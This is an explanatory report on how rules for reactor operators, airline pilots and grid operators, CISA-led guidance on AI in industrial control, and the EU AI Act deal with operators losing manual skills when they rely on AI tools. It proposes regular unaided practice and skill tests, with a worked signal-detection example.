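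A pilot who misses the minimum must make three take-offs and landings supervised by a check pilot. One take-off must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the worst visibility the airline is approved for. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres and must certify that the pilot is proficient.

Most pilots therefore meet the 90-day rule through practice alone and have their skill tested only after a lapse. Airlines also check their pilots regularly under other rules, but pilots can pass those checks with some of the automation on. The 90-day rule does not require anyone to switch off the autopilot or flight director, and it does not cover navigation. The Inspector General's audit also found that the regulator could not tell how often pilots flew by hand.

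### Grid operators

NERC's standards for North American grid operators emphasize training more than recent practice. As of 2025, its training standard, PER-005-2, required grid companies to list the real-time tasks that reliability depends on and train their operators to do them. Companies had to verify at least once that each operator could perform their assigned tasks, and again if a task was new or had changed. Some companies, including those responsible for the grid's most critical operating limits, also had to provide emergency training on a simulator or something similar.

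Verifying a skill once does not protect against its decay. An operator who passed in 2018 could still meet a one-time requirement years later without having done the task since, although a good training programme would do more than the minimum.

A separate NERC standard, EOP-008-2, covers the loss of a control centre. Companies must have a plan to get backup systems fully working within two hours. They must test the plan once a year, including at least two continuous hours on the backup. This tests whether the backup works and how quickly people can start using it but, like most real losses of monitoring, it does not show whether operators could run the grid without either system.

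### The agencies' guidance on AI

The reactor, airline and grid rules all date from before AI advisory tools became common. In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies published guidance on AI in industrial control. They warn that relying heavily on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they would need when it fails.

Its main remedy is to teach staff enough about AI to interpret its output, and to have them check that output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings, or what they can see and hear. This should help people catch bad advice, and it gives them a reason to keep looking at the process. But checking a working tool's answer is easier than finding the answer without the tool, so the training might not prepare them for an outage.

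The agencies also recommend clear operating procedures and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. These measures give operators a chance to take over, but they do not ensure that they still have the skill to do so.

A more useful recommendation for testing is that owners agree with suppliers on when AI features can be disabled, because an owner cannot test how operators perform without a tool unless someone can switch it off.

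The agencies say that keeping people involved in decisions also "maintains human training, which is critical in an emergency", but that depends on what those people do. An operator who approves 20 recommendations in a shift without opening the underlying readings is involved in every decision but gets almost no practice in diagnosis.

In a fictional example from the guidance, a company uses AI to predict generator failures and aims for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. It could meet all three targets while its staff forgot how to recognise a failing generator. The company could check for this by adding a fourth target for how many failures staff can predict without the AI.

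The agencies do not recommend any particular amount of practice or a test of unaided performance. Following the guidance is also voluntary.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, treats AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that controls the pressure in a water main could well qualify, but an assistant that only summarises reports might not, even if operators came to depend on it.

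Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being aware of automation bias and being able to disregard the system's output or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The power to stop a system is of limited use if nobody can do its work afterwards. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they are competent to work when the AI is unavailable. A utility might try to satisfy Article 26 with a course on how the tool works, without testing its operators with the tool off.

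These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Utilities installing AI now could use the delay to measure how well their operators work without it.

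### From counting hours to testing skill

The table compares what each set of rules or guidance requires.

| Rules or guidance | Counts practice | Tests skill | Tests it with the AI tool absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Yes, shifts and usually particular tasks | Every year | Not required |
| US airline pilots (90-day rule) | Yes, take-offs and landings | Only after a lapse | Not required |
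| NERC standards for grid operators | No minimum for working without tools | At least once for each task | Not required |
| Cyber agencies' guidance | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Requires competence but sets no test | No |

Gan and Gan propose adapting the reactor rules to work that people do with AI. Staff would do a minimum amount of work and take a regular test, both without the AI, and anyone who fell below the minimum would return to work under supervision. The minimum would depend on how many faults the staff need to catch, rather than a fixed number of hours.

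Suppose a grid company decides that, without its AI assistant, operators must catch 70% of dangerous equipment outages while raising false alarms on no more than 20% of safe ones. That requires a d′ of about 1.37. As a first guess, the company could have operators work unaided for an hour a month, then test everyone after a year. If the average score was clearly below 1.37, it would increase the practice and, until scores recovered, plan to postpone maintenance whenever the assistant failed, so that operators had fewer outages to judge.
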